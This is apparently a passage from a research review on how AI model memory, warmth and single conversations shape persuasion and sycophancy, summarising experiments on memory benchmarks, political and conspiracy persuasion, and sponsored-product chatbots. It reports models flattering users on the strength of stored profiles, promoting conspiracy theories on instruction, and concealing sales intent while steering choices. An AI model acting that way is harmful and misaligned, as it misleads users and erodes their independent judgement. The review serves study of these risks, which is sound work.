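This predicts that people's desire to return to a friendly assistant will hold steady or grow while their enjoyment declines. If both decline, people are just getting bored. Kirk and colleagues report signs that wanting and enjoyment separate with relationship-seeking models, although they mainly measured wanting by sadness when conversations ended, which is not quite the same as a desire to start another.

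The distinction also matters for how companies build these systems. Kirk and colleagues point out that companies usually train models on people's reactions to single interactions, which is when a relationship-seeking style is most appealing. Memory could increase wanting in a more ordinary way, because a competing assistant would start without any record of the user's earlier conversations.

### Why memory and warmth might backfire

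Teeny, Siev and colleagues (2021), in *A Review and Conceptual Framework for Understanding Personalized Matching Effects in Persuasion*, note that most research favours personalized matching but describe cases where it backfired. *Personalized to Persuade* found that contextualization and warmth each made an assistant less persuasive when used alone, and it proposes several explanations for such failures.

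A personal reference can reveal an intent to persuade. The contextualized assistant in that experiment introduced its explanations with "Let me explain it based on your background in" followed by the participant's field. Someone who notices this may wonder whether the assistant is trying to persuade them and start looking for flaws in its explanation. If so, openly mentioning a stored note should persuade less than silently using the same note. The lists of sources ChatGPT shows below some replies would then also give users some protection.

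Users may also find a reference to an earlier conversation intrusive without suspecting an ulterior motive. Daniel might believe that the assistant is trying to help and still dislike being reminded of something he said in March. Teeny warns that too much personalization can feel invasive. If that feeling reduces the assistant's influence, the loss should be greater for sensitive details than for trivial ones, whereas suspicion about motives could arise even from a mention of football.

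A simpler problem is that irrelevant material can dilute the impact of relevant material. The contextualized answers in *Personalized to Persuade* were about 21 words longer, and the added analogies contained no information about the flood-defence budget that participants were judging. If dilution is the cause, a personal detail should do no harm when it is itself a reason, as when Daniel's savings determine whether he can afford to change jobs. Dilution can't be the whole explanation, though, because contextualization added as many words to the warm answers without making them less persuasive.

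Warmth may also reduce an assistant's influence. According to the stereotype content model, people judge others on both warmth and competence, and an assistant that uses a lot of praise and emojis may seem less competent. Earlier research cited in *Personalized to Persuade* found that when people were trying to be accurate, sources who seemed competent but cold persuaded them more than sources who seemed warm but incompetent. Warmth should therefore reduce an assistant's influence more when a user asks about a tax return than when they ask about a quarrel with a friend. If users rate a warm assistant as just as competent as a less warm one, any loss of influence must have another cause.

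### Steering and amplification

None of these arguments establishes whether the AI would steer users or amplify their existing views. Steering means moving a user towards an aim that someone else has chosen, such as supporting a policy or buying a product. Amplification means strengthening what the user already believes. Teeny compares an AI model to "a tireless therapist" that reaffirms a person's own interests and beliefs. Such a model could strongly influence a user without serving any third party's goal.

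The usual persuasion experiment can miss amplification. Suppose half the participants rate their support for a policy at 30 out of 100 and the other half at 70, and each talks to an assistant that agrees with them. If the first half drops to 20 and the second rises to 80, the average stays at 50. A researcher who looked only at the average would report no effect, although everyone had moved 10 points. To detect amplification, researchers have to measure whether people move further in the direction they already leaned, or become more certain.

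Memory could help an assistant steer people or amplify the views they already hold. A note that Daniel dislikes risk could help an employer's chatbot steer him by finding the argument most likely to make him stay. The same note could lead a general assistant to keep telling him that caution is wise, which would amplify his view if he already thinks so. *Personalized to Persuade* tests only steering. Its assistant had no information about participants' initial decisions and gave everyone the same counterarguments, so the negative results for contextualization don't show whether an agreeable assistant with memory would entrench people's views.

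An assistant that reinforces a user's views could make those views either harder or easier to change later. Petty and Cacioppo expect people to be slower to abandon opinions they hold more confidently, so months of agreement might make a user harder to persuade. But agreement might also build trust that an operator could later exploit. To test this, an assistant could agree with some users for several weeks and stay neutral with others, then argue against both groups on the same subject. If the users it agreed with change their views less than the others do, agreement has mainly entrenched their views. If they change their views more, the trust built through agreement has made them easier to persuade.

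## Tests on models: how stored memories change the answers

Researchers can test whether memory makes a model more agreeable without studying its effect on users. They ask the model the same question with and without a user's stored memories in the context window, then compare the replies. A model can answer the same question differently each time, so they repeat this with many questions and users. Another model usually scores the replies, and people check a sample of its scores.

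Most of these tests look for sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or mirror the user more than the facts or good advice warrant. Agreement alone isn't sycophancy, because an assistant that remembers Daniel's savings and tells him he can afford to change jobs may both please him and be right. The tests therefore need questions for which someone other than the user has decided what a good answer is.

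### Advice after two weeks of real use

In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, Jain, Park and colleagues (2026) recruited 38 US students to use a chatbot running on GPT 4.1 Mini for whatever they would normally ask an AI. The students sent it an average of 90 messages each over two weeks. A model then condensed each student's history into a profile of at most 20 sentences, mainly about personality.

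The test questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The researchers picked ten posts whose writers the forum had judged to be in the wrong, and had ChatGPT rewrite them so that any student could plausibly have sent them. Five models answered each question with no context, with a student's full conversation history, and with a student's profile. As a further control, they answered after unrelated chats of the same length that contained nothing about any user. GPT-4o then judged each reply, counting it as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

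| Model | Replies finding no fault, without context | Change after unrelated chats | Change with full history | Change with profile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +9* | +12* | +45* |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | −1 | +2 | +33* |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +5* | +4* | +16* |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | −9* | +5 | +3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +15* | +25* | −6 |

An asterisk marks statistically significant changes. All changes are in percentage points, although Jain and colleagues write them with a percent sign, which is easy to misread. In 30% of its replies without context, Gemini found no fault, so a rise of 45 points takes that share to roughly 75%. A relative increase of 45% would have taken it only to about 44%.

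Profiles don't always make a model much more agreeable. When the researchers analysed all the types of context together, profiles increased GPT 5.1's agreeableness by only 6 points, though the increase was statistically significant.

These increases probably overstate the effect of the stored information itself. The profiles, unlike the full histories, came with an instruction to use the person's traits in the reply, and Jain and colleagues acknowledge that this instruction may matter more than the information. The unrelated chats also made three of the models more agreeable, so some of the effect of a real history may not depend on information about the user.

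Some of the rewritten conflicts are also less clear-cut than the forum's verdicts suggest. In one, a friend's long hair keeps ending up in the food she cooks, and the user asks whether it was wrong to suggest a hairnet. Many sensible people would say no. The comparison still shows that a profile can change a model's verdict on identical behaviour, but the change doesn't always make the verdict worse.

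### Why failure rates range from a few points to nearly everything

Four other studies from 2026 give very different impressions of how serious the problem is. Each introduced a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions with a scoring rule.

*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models a list of invented memories followed by a question that called for an objective answer. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026), which introduced the MIST benchmark, simulated conversations in which a user defends a mistaken belief, then stored them with three commercial memory systems. *MemSyco-Bench* (Xiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared seven memory systems on tasks where the model should ignore a memory, limit its use, update it or rely on it. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) measured how often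 14 models agreed with invented users when they should have challenged them.

| Study | Where the questions came from | What counts as a failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pulipaka and colleagues | An automated search for memories and questions that make models fail | At least one reply in three clearly defers to the user's stored beliefs or identity | Median failure rate of 97% |
| Bensal and colleagues | Published test questions on science, medicine and morals | A correct answer changes to the user's earlier error | For GPT-5.2 on moral questions, 6% with the full conversation and 17–41% with memory systems |
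| Xiang and colleagues | Factual questions paired with a misleading memory | The answer follows the memory | For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, 19% without memory and 32–43% with memory systems |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | Messages written to tempt a model into agreeing with a particular user | The model fails to challenge a claim that needs correcting | Average rise of 7 points with that user's profile |

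The 97% figure is high largely because Pulipaka and colleagues selected questions that models tended to fail. Their search started with a theme, generated memories and a question, tried variations, and favoured those that most reliably made three models fail. The researchers then tested the best candidates on other models, and human annotators removed unrealistic ones. Each scenario may be realistic, but the search did not measure how often users encounter one like it.

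The scoring rule raises the rate further, because a model fails a question if any of its three replies fails. If each reply had an independent 50% chance of failing, the model would fail 87.5% of the questions. Pulipaka and colleagues chose this rule because a single bad reply can have serious consequences. That is reasonable for a safety test, but it makes the result a poor guide to how often individual replies fail.

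The 97% also includes failures that would have happened without memories, whereas Meta's 7 points are the difference between replies with and without them. In the Meta study, models without memories agreed too readily in between 0.2% and 48% of replies, depending on the model. Pulipaka and colleagues found substantially fewer failures when they removed the memories, so memories account for part of the 97%.

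The Meta study has the most useful controls for estimating what a profile adds. A profile of a different invented user barely changed the rate, so the effect depended on the profile matching the person who seemed to be writing. A long conversation about science and coding lowered the rate by 1.5 points, while long personal conversations raised it by about 2 points, even when they came from a different user. A matching profile also had less effect when thousands of words separated it from the user's message.

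The profile's effect varied widely between models, adding 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. Bhattacharjee and colleagues describe their work as a stress test rather than an estimate of how products in use behave, since real memories are often sparse and real messages are seldom written to elicit the behaviour being tested. The companies' own memory features might do better or worse, but Jain and colleagues point out that researchers cannot test them through the models' programming interfaces.

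### When notes are worse than the whole conversation

In the MIST tests, models often did worse with notes on a conversation than with the conversation itself. Claude Sonnet 4.6 switched from the right answer to the user's error on 1.6% of moral questions when it had the full conversation, and on 40.2% when it had notes made by Mem0, one of the commercial systems.

Bensal and colleagues attribute this mainly to what the notes leave out. In one simulated conversation, a user insists that adenine pairs with uracil in DNA, and the assistant explains that it pairs with thymine. If the note records only that the user believes in the uracil pairing, a model that reads the note instead of the whole conversation gets the mistake without the correction.

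The researchers tested this explanation by changing the conversations. When the assistant challenged the user's moral view instead of supporting it, the error rate with Mem0 fell only from 43.7% to 42.1%, as expected if Mem0 discards what the assistant says. With Zep, which keeps more of the assistant's side, the rate fell from 24.8% to 15.7%. When the user admitted the mistake, the rate with Mem0 dropped to 6.9%, presumably because the admission was in the user's own words.

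Ordinary prose summaries of various lengths led to just over half as many errors on moral questions, on average, as the notes did, so shortening the conversation does not fully explain the problem. The way the software introduces the text also affects the error rate. The full conversation led to errors on 12.6% of moral questions with a minimal introduction, but on 21.4% when the software presented it as a set of memories about the user. A model may treat text with that label as something it should follow.

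The damage was much smaller on science and medicine questions, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 3.0% with the full conversation to 6.8% with Mem0. Moral questions offered only two answers, and the correct one was based on broad agreement among people rather than on a fact the model could recall. Memory may therefore sway models most when they have few facts to rely on.

Memory also helped when the user was right. A model that gives weight to what a user has said will pick up their knowledge as well as their errors. On science questions that a model had first got wrong, memories of a user's correct view led it to the right answer 38% to 43% of the time, compared with 40% when it had the full conversation.

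Giving a model the full conversation is sometimes no safer than giving it stored notes. Xiang and colleagues included cases where a user's preference conflicts with evidence, such as when a favourite laptop has worse specifications than another. Given the full dialogue, the small model Qwen3-8B followed the preference 99% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash followed it 40% of the time. With memory systems, DeepSeek-V4-Flash's rate ranged from 16% to 98%. The content of the notes seems to matter more than whether the system uses notes.

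Models often answered wrongly even when the right memory was retrieved. With Qwen3-8B, a memory system called A-Mem retrieved both a user's old preference and the updated one in 99% of cases, but the model answered correctly in only 24%. Better search would not fix this, because the model already had both preferences and chose badly between them.

### Irrelevant details and emotional judgements

A memory can distort an answer without making it more flattering. Pulipaka and colleagues also tested whether memories from one part of a user's life affected answers about another, such as a memory about schooling in a reply about health. The median model failed on 53% of these questions, compared with only 4% for GPT-5.2. When the researchers randomly swapped memories between questions, failures fell by a factor of 2 to 12, so particular combinations of memories and questions caused most of them.

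People are much better than models at ignoring such details. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of someone who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help them sleep. An assistant that follows the stored preference recommends fast tracks. When a single preference was irrelevant to a request, people ignored it 86% of the time, while four models did so between 6% and 38% of the time, even though they had explicit instructions to judge whether the preference applied.

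A user's profile can even change how a model interprets a third person's feelings. In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), Fang, Xu and colleagues at Amazon gave 15 models a standard test of emotional understanding. In one question, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the correct answer is that he most likely feels joy. The user's income or family has no bearing on how Kevin feels. The researchers still removed any question if at least a fifth of their annotators thought its answer might vary with a person's background.

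Adding a user profile significantly changed the scores of 11 models, and nearly all of those did worse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 91% without a profile, 80% when the user was wealthy and well connected, and 77% when the user faced poverty or other barriers. Six models scored significantly higher with advantaged users than with disadvantaged ones, by 1 to 5 points. One small model scored higher with disadvantaged users.

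Having any user profile harmed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answers more than having the wrong kind. The gap between social groups is worrying because it is systematic, but distraction by irrelevant information is the larger problem in these figures. The researchers also turned a second test into requests for advice, such as what to do about anxiety before a presentation. In that test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet chose worse recommendations for women and non-binary users than for men. All of these models are now old, so the gaps may be different sizes in current assistants.

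### Models whose stated views drift

The stored text in the tests so far describes the user, but a long conversation can also change a model's positions on the subject discussed. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. They recorded models' positions, had them debate another model or read about a subject, and then asked the same questions again.

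After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5's stated position had changed in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet's in 24.9%. Reading had a weaker effect on most models, although Grok 4 changed its position on 27.2% of political questions after reading long texts. When GPT-5 looked up material for itself, only 1.7% of its positions changed.

The researchers also gave models tasks in which choosing a tool implied a position, such as ordering disposable or reusable cutlery. The models' choices shifted as well as their stated views, though not always by as much. GPT-5's choices changed in 40.6% of cases after a debate.

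This experiment covered text within a single session, not memory across sessions. But chat-history retrieval could bring the earlier arguments into a new conversation. A user who persuaded an assistant on Monday might then find that it still agrees on Thursday, and mistake this for independent confirmation. None of these studies tested that case.

### A memory designed to persuade

The systems above store information to make an assistant more helpful, and any extra agreement is a side effect. In *MERIT*, Kirti, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) built a memory designed to persuade. It supports a sales agent that talks to the same motor-insurance customers at each annual renewal. The memory records each customer's past negotiations, their apparent trust, and which kinds of appeal worked on them and why. The agent receives the relevant parts of this record before it replies, and the underlying model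 does not change.

The 60 fictional customers each have a personality, an income level and about ten years of conversations, during which accidents or changes in income can alter how they negotiate. Language models wrote most of the dialogue, and people contributed some. MERIT did better than other memory methods on every measure in the study. Its replies scored 4.10 out of 5 for persuasive appeal with one model and 4.74 with another.

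Ordinary assistant memory may lack this kind of learning from a person's responses, which evidently takes no special training to build. Its value with real customers is much less certain, because a language model playing a cautious customer may respond reliably to whatever appeal suits the description "cautious". A record of past successes could therefore be far more informative about simulated people than about real ones.

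### Remedies and what they cost

Instructing a model to be careful with memories is easy, but it tends to suppress useful personalization as well. When Xiang and colleagues added such an instruction, DeepSeek-V4-Flash with the full dialogue became 31.6 points more accurate when memory and evidence conflicted. But on tasks that required using a memory, accuracy fell by 13 to 21 points across the systems tested. Asking the model "Are you sure?" lowered average accuracy by 10 to 28 points.

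Software can instead withhold memories that seem unrelated to the question. Pulipaka and colleagues included only memories whose meaning was close enough to the user's message. The strictest setting cut failures on the sycophancy questions from 88% to 14%, but failures to use a helpful memory rose from 20% to 97%, barely different from switching memory off. Having a second model choose the memories reduced the leakage of irrelevant details from 50% to 31% but left sycophancy almost unchanged, probably because a user's opinion on a subject seems relevant to a question about it.

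Feng and colleagues proposed a more selective method, RP-Reasoner, which uses the phrasing of a request to infer what the user wants. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a stored preference makes it 70% likely that a user wants rhythmic music. Someone who wanted rhythmic music would ask for help falling asleep perhaps 5% of the time, while someone who wanted calm music would do so 60% of the time. Given a request for help falling asleep, the chance that the user wants rhythmic music drops to about 16%, so the assistant should set the preference aside.

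This method improved the models' judgement of what users wanted by about 35% and reduced the severity of errors by 26%. It also fixed about 80% of a set of bad replies from a large commercial assistant. That last figure is encouraging, but the set included only bad replies, so the test doesn't show how many good replies the method would have made worse.

Changing what the system stores may work better than asking a model to disregard it. Bensal and colleagues tried three changes to Mem0, which had an error rate of 41.0% on moral questions. A warning that memories might contain misconceptions reduced this to 26.5%. Including the assistant's side of the conversation reduced it to 20.3%, and replacing the notes with a prose summary reduced it to 12.8%. Besides reducing sycophancy, the last two changes slightly improved scores on a separate test of recall.

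Neither approach is ready for everyday use. Including the assistant's side of the conversation sometimes produced notes that attributed the assistant's corrections to the user, and the summaries had no way to reconcile new information with old. The obvious next step would be to try a system that keeps both sides and records who said what.

Extra training can also help a model ignore irrelevant personal details. Fang and colleagues trained two small models on 500 examples in which the better answer disregarded the user's profile. In one model, a 5.5-point advantage for privileged users became a 2.3-point disadvantage, and in the other, the gap shrank from 1.7 points to 0.4. Both models became slightly worse at following instructions, which may matter when they are told to take a user's circumstances into account.

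### From replies to people

In one part of their study, Jain and colleagues asked the students to rate how closely two models' explanations of possible government policies matched their own views. The models covered ten political topics, with and without the student's conversation history. History alone made no significant difference. But the better a model had guessed a student's politics, the closer its explanations came to the student's views. An accurate guess moved the rating by a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale.

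Those ratings measure resemblance, and the students did not report whether an explanation had changed their minds or made them more certain. The advice tests also did not measure how anyone responded to being told they had done nothing wrong. A person might accept that verdict, dismiss it as flattery, or never have doubted it.

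## Experiments with a single conversation: changes in belief and action

Most experiments that test whether a chatbot changes people's minds involve a single conversation. The chatbot has no record of the participant, or at most a short statement of their views from a few minutes earlier. These experiments measure how much a chatbot influences a stranger, which provides a baseline for judging the effects of memory and emotional attunement.

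### Opinions on policies and candidates

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* covers the most people and models. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 76,977 UK adults for three experiments with 19 models, from very small open models to GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. In each conversation, a model argued for one of 707 political positions, using one of eight strategies such as telling stories or presenting evidence. A conversation raised agreement with the position by an average of 9.4 percentage points across the versions tested.

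Some participants only read a 200-word persuasive message. Messages by GPT-4o raised agreement by 6.1 points and messages by GPT-4.5 by 6.9. Conversations with the same models raised it by 2.9 and 3.6 points more, so reading a message produced about two-thirds of the effect of a conversation. Some of the remaining third may come from the extra arguments that fit into a nine-minute conversation rather than from responding to the person. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025) found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one, but a difference of 3 points is easy to miss without a very large sample.

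Larger models were more persuasive, but training mattered more than size. Models built with ten times the computing power were 1.6 points more persuasive on average, whereas two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were 3.5 points apart. Hackenburg and colleagues also trained a model to predict which of at least 12 candidate replies would change a participant's opinion most, and then sent only that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model from about 6 points to 9, roughly the same as the older version of GPT-4o. Giving models information about the participant added less than half a point. The researchers estimate that a chatbot combining every advantage they tested would shift opinions by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points among people who initially disagreed.

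Opinions of presidential candidates moved much less. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) ran experiments before elections in the US, Canada and Poland. In the US, about 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) put the resulting shift in opinion at 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale, and note that political advertising typically shifts vote choices by less than one point. The share of participants who said they would vote for the chatbot's candidate rose by 2.1 percentage points for Harris and 1.4 for Trump.

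The shifts in Canada were larger, at 5.0 points for Mark Carney and 7.2 for Pierre Poilievre. When Lin and colleagues told the chatbot to avoid facts and evidence, Poilievre's gain fell to 2.5 points, though Carney's did not change significantly. In Massachusetts, a chatbot moved opinions on a ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs by more than 10 points. Most voters had probably given psychedelics far less thought than they had given Trump.

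### Conspiracy theories, for and against

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) tested whether evidence could weaken belief in conspiracy theories among 2,190 Americans who believed one. Participants described the theory and their reasons for believing it, and GPT-4 Turbo spent about eight minutes rebutting those reasons. Belief fell by 16.8 points more than in the control group in one experiment and by 12.3 points more in another. In the first, 27% of the treated believers ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. Many psychologists had expected conspiracy theories to resist evidence, because they thought people held them to satisfy a need for certainty or control.

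The chatbot had each participant's written reasons from the start, much as an assistant with memory might. But every treated participant talked to a chatbot that had this information, so the experiment can't show how much the information helped.

Two months later, belief had not detectably recovered, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out a rebound of more than about 2 points. This is very different from the changes in political opinion, which faded. One possible reason is that people keep hearing arguments about immigration in the news, whereas someone who has learned why the evidence for a faked moon landing fails may never encounter a better case for it.

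Chatbots can also strengthen belief in conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then randomly assigned them a chatbot that argued for or against it. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against it. The difference in size was not statistically significant. The standard GPT-4o had similar effects in both directions, and it argued for the theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

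Debunking more often produced large changes in belief, an advantage the averages don't show. Among people whose chatbot argued against the theory, 16% moved at least 40 points in the direction it argued, compared with 7% of those whose chatbot argued for it. Promotion more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it than that it was true. But participants rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger and found it more collaborative, perhaps because it supported an idea they already found partly credible.

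After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the chatbot had misled them, and a second chatbot rebutted the first one's false claims. This correction lowered belief to 5.8 points below its starting level. Few people would get such a thorough correction in ordinary use, let alone within minutes.

Safeguards vary widely between newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in a theory by 16 to 23 points when told to promote it. GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in most of these conversations, and belief fell by 14 points. So a company can evidently build a capable model that resists being used this way.

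### Contests with human experts

A shift of 10 points is hard to interpret without knowing what a skilled person could achieve in the same conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI with expert humans in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants weren't told whether they were typing to a human or an AI. Three of the four studies measured opinions on ten UK policies.

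The researchers ran a tournament among 1,154 ordinary people to find the most persuasive tenth, and recruited debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies. To encourage the humans to try hard, the researchers awarded up to £1,000 to the best performers among the selected laypeople, debaters and canvassers.

| Persuaders | Preparation | Effect on agreement (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
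|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | A week's notice of the policies | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 selected laypeople | About 13 tournament conversations each | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of those debaters, after coaching | About 8 more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The lead over coached debaters comes from the second study alone, while the other figures combine several studies. After allowing for chance, the researchers found no one among the 275 people in the first two studies who was more persuasive than the AI.

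During coaching, debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. They could also see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with more facts, but their improvement of about one point was not statistically significant.

Limiting the AI's speed and message length worked much better. Debaters wrote about 54 words per message and took 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers made the AI write about 55 words per message and take about 92 seconds over each, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to zero. The margin of error was about 1.7 points either way, so either side could still have a small advantage.

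Under the limits, participants rated the AI about 12 points lower out of 100 both for strong arguments and for teaching them something. Its ratings for making people feel understood and for being enjoyable fell by 6 or 7 points, and people found the slower AI more human. This suggests that warmth was not the main source of the AI's lead. If it were, we would expect the ratings of warmth to have fallen most.

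### Why the number of claims matters

The leading explanation for AI's advantage is claim density, the number of fact-checkable claims, true or false, that a persuader makes in a conversation. In the contest with experts, the AI made about 37 claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far opinions moved.

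The Levers experiments support this. Opinions moved 8.3 points when Hackenburg and colleagues told models only to be as persuasive as possible, and 10.6 points when they told models to provide facts and evidence. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Deep canvassing, a technique built on sympathetic listening and personal stories, moved opinions less than the simple instruction to be persuasive. This is some reason to doubt that emotional attunement makes a chatbot much more persuasive in a single political conversation.

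But claim density can't be the whole explanation. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before, an increase of 54%, which implies a total of only four or five. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as they did and was no more persuasive, so the human persuaders apparently had some other strength that made up for making fewer claims. The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of claims, because the limits on the AI changed the length, speed and content of its messages together.

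Hackenburg and colleagues suggest three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive, but their data can't distinguish between them. Each claim might add a little, a long list might make a case look strong, or more claims might raise the chance of including the one argument that matters to this person. Memory would increase persuasion most if the last reason is right. An assistant that knew which argument mattered to Daniel, the user weighing a job offer, could make that argument and leave out the other 36.

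False claims persuade about as well as true ones, probably because people can't tell them apart. Nobody can check 37 claims in a 14-minute conversation. In the contest with experts, participants were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up when a larger share of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05). The feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with false claims as with true ones.

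Persuasive instructions can therefore make a model less accurate without making it less influential. Overall, 81% of claims in the Levers experiments were accurate. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told the newer GPT-4o to concentrate on facts and evidence, its accuracy fell to 62%, from 78% under other instructions. This may be because a model that has to keep producing facts runs out of accurate ones.

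This doesn't mean that lying helps. When the same researchers told one model to use fabricated information, it became no more persuasive. But this was a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

In the conspiracy experiments, Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. This reduced its effect when promoting a theory from 11.9 points to 4.6, but hardly changed its effect when debunking one. The drop was partly because the model ended up arguing against the theory in some conversations. Even when it argued for the theory as instructed, though, its effect was only 64% as large as without the accuracy instruction.

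The number of substantive claims per conversation, averaged over both directions, fell only from 12.6 to 12.0. So the kind of claim seems to matter as well as the number, at least when the conclusion is false and few true facts support it. In most policy debates, both sides can draw on plenty of accurate material, so a rule against false claims would probably reduce persuasion less. Such a rule also doesn't prevent deception, since a chatbot can still mislead people by selecting true but suggestive facts and leaving out their context.

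### From opinions to actions

Signing a real petition is a stricter test of persuasion than reporting an opinion on a slider. Hackenburg and colleagues found that a conversation of about seven minutes raised the share of people who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points in their first study and 19.7 in their second. The petitions covered subjects such as nuclear weapons, voting reform and the treatment of pigs.

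Participants in the first study also gave about 8 pence more of their bonus to the group behind the petition. In a more tedious task, clicking the screen up to 100 times to raise money, the effect was only 2.3 clicks, and it was no longer significant when the researchers excluded a petition on child poverty.

The second study compared eight strategies, and its results help explain why changing more opinions did not bring more signatures. Presenting facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but increased signatures the least, by 16.2 points over the control group. Helping people plan when and how they would act increased signatures by 21.2 points, leading them from a shared value to an explicit pledge by 20.6, and letting the model combine all the strategies by 23.7. Appeals to empathy and outrage increased signatures more than facts did, but less than plans or pledges.

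Across the versions in the first study, how much participants felt they had learned also correlated strongly with how far their support rose (0.87) but not with signing (−0.15). This fits the finding that signing rose mainly among existing supporters, who probably needed a plan or a pledge more than further reasons.

Lin and colleagues found a similar division in the US election experiment. Chatbots changed candidate preferences mainly among opponents, while supporters became more likely to say they would vote. A study that measures only opinions, or includes only people who disagree with the chatbot, could therefore miss much of its political effect.

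It is less clear how much of the effect on signing came from persuasion in the usual sense. The control group talked about an unrelated subject, such as recycling, before getting the chance to sign, so some of the increase might come from spending seven minutes on the petition and being asked to sign it. That would also explain why such different strategies produced fairly similar results. Adding a group whose chatbot described the petition and asked people once to sign, without arguing for it, would help settle this.

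In the last study comparing AI with experts, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Hackenburg and colleagues recruited 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. Compared with a neutral chat, the canvassers increased donations by about 7 pence per person and Claude Opus 4.6 by about 21 pence. Claude was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, which is different information from facts about child poverty. The canvassers may also have been better at raising money in person than by typing.

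The largest effect was in a shopping experiment. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly labelled a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored, then had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive. With an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored books higher, 22.4% of people chose one. The share was 26.8% with a chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% when the chatbot actively promoted them.

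Only 22% of people who talked to the chatbot that promoted sponsored books reported noticing any bias. When the researchers told the chatbot to hide its intent, only 15% did, and 40.7% of the people who talked to this version still chose a sponsored book.

People who had chosen under the chatbot's influence were about as likely as the others to keep their book when offered a dollar instead. Learning about the sponsorship reduced the share who kept it by about 5 percentage points. Choosing between unfamiliar books is an easy decision to influence, though, because people start with no firm preference and lose little if they choose badly. The 61% figure therefore can't be assumed to apply to decisions like switching banks.

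Conversations that promoted a conspiracy theory had less effect on what people would say publicly than on what they believed. Costello and colleagues asked people to write a social media post about their conspiracy theory before and after the conversation, and to rate how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory fell by 24 points. After Claude or Grok promoted the theory, that share rose by less than 9 points, which was not statistically significant, although belief had risen by more than 20. People may be more careful with a doubtful claim when their reputation is at stake. The posts were never published, so the experiment measured only intentions.

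### Labels and warnings

Telling people that an AI wrote a message does little to make it less persuasive. In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a policy. They told some participants that an expert AI wrote it, told others that a human expert did, and gave the rest no author. The messages moved opinions by 9.7 points on average, and the AI label made no significant difference. Older participants, though, reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one.

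The same seems to hold for conversations. *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) describes an experiment in which 955 people discussed a doubtful belief with GPT-4o. Some believed they were talking to an AI, and others believed they were talking to an expert. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by about 12 points in both groups.

Disclosing what the chatbot is trying to do has a much larger effect than labeling it as AI. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, had 1,500 UK adults talk to the same persuasive chatbot under three conditions. Opinions moved 12.6 points without a label and 13.1 points with a prominent AI label. In the third group, participants also read the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its goal. Their opinions moved only 6.3 points.

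The AI label probably didn't reduce persuasion because people already knew they were talking to a chatbot. At least 98% of participants in every group recognized this, with or without a label. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to inform users that they are talking to a chatbot, but on this evidence the rule will not do much to reduce persuasion.

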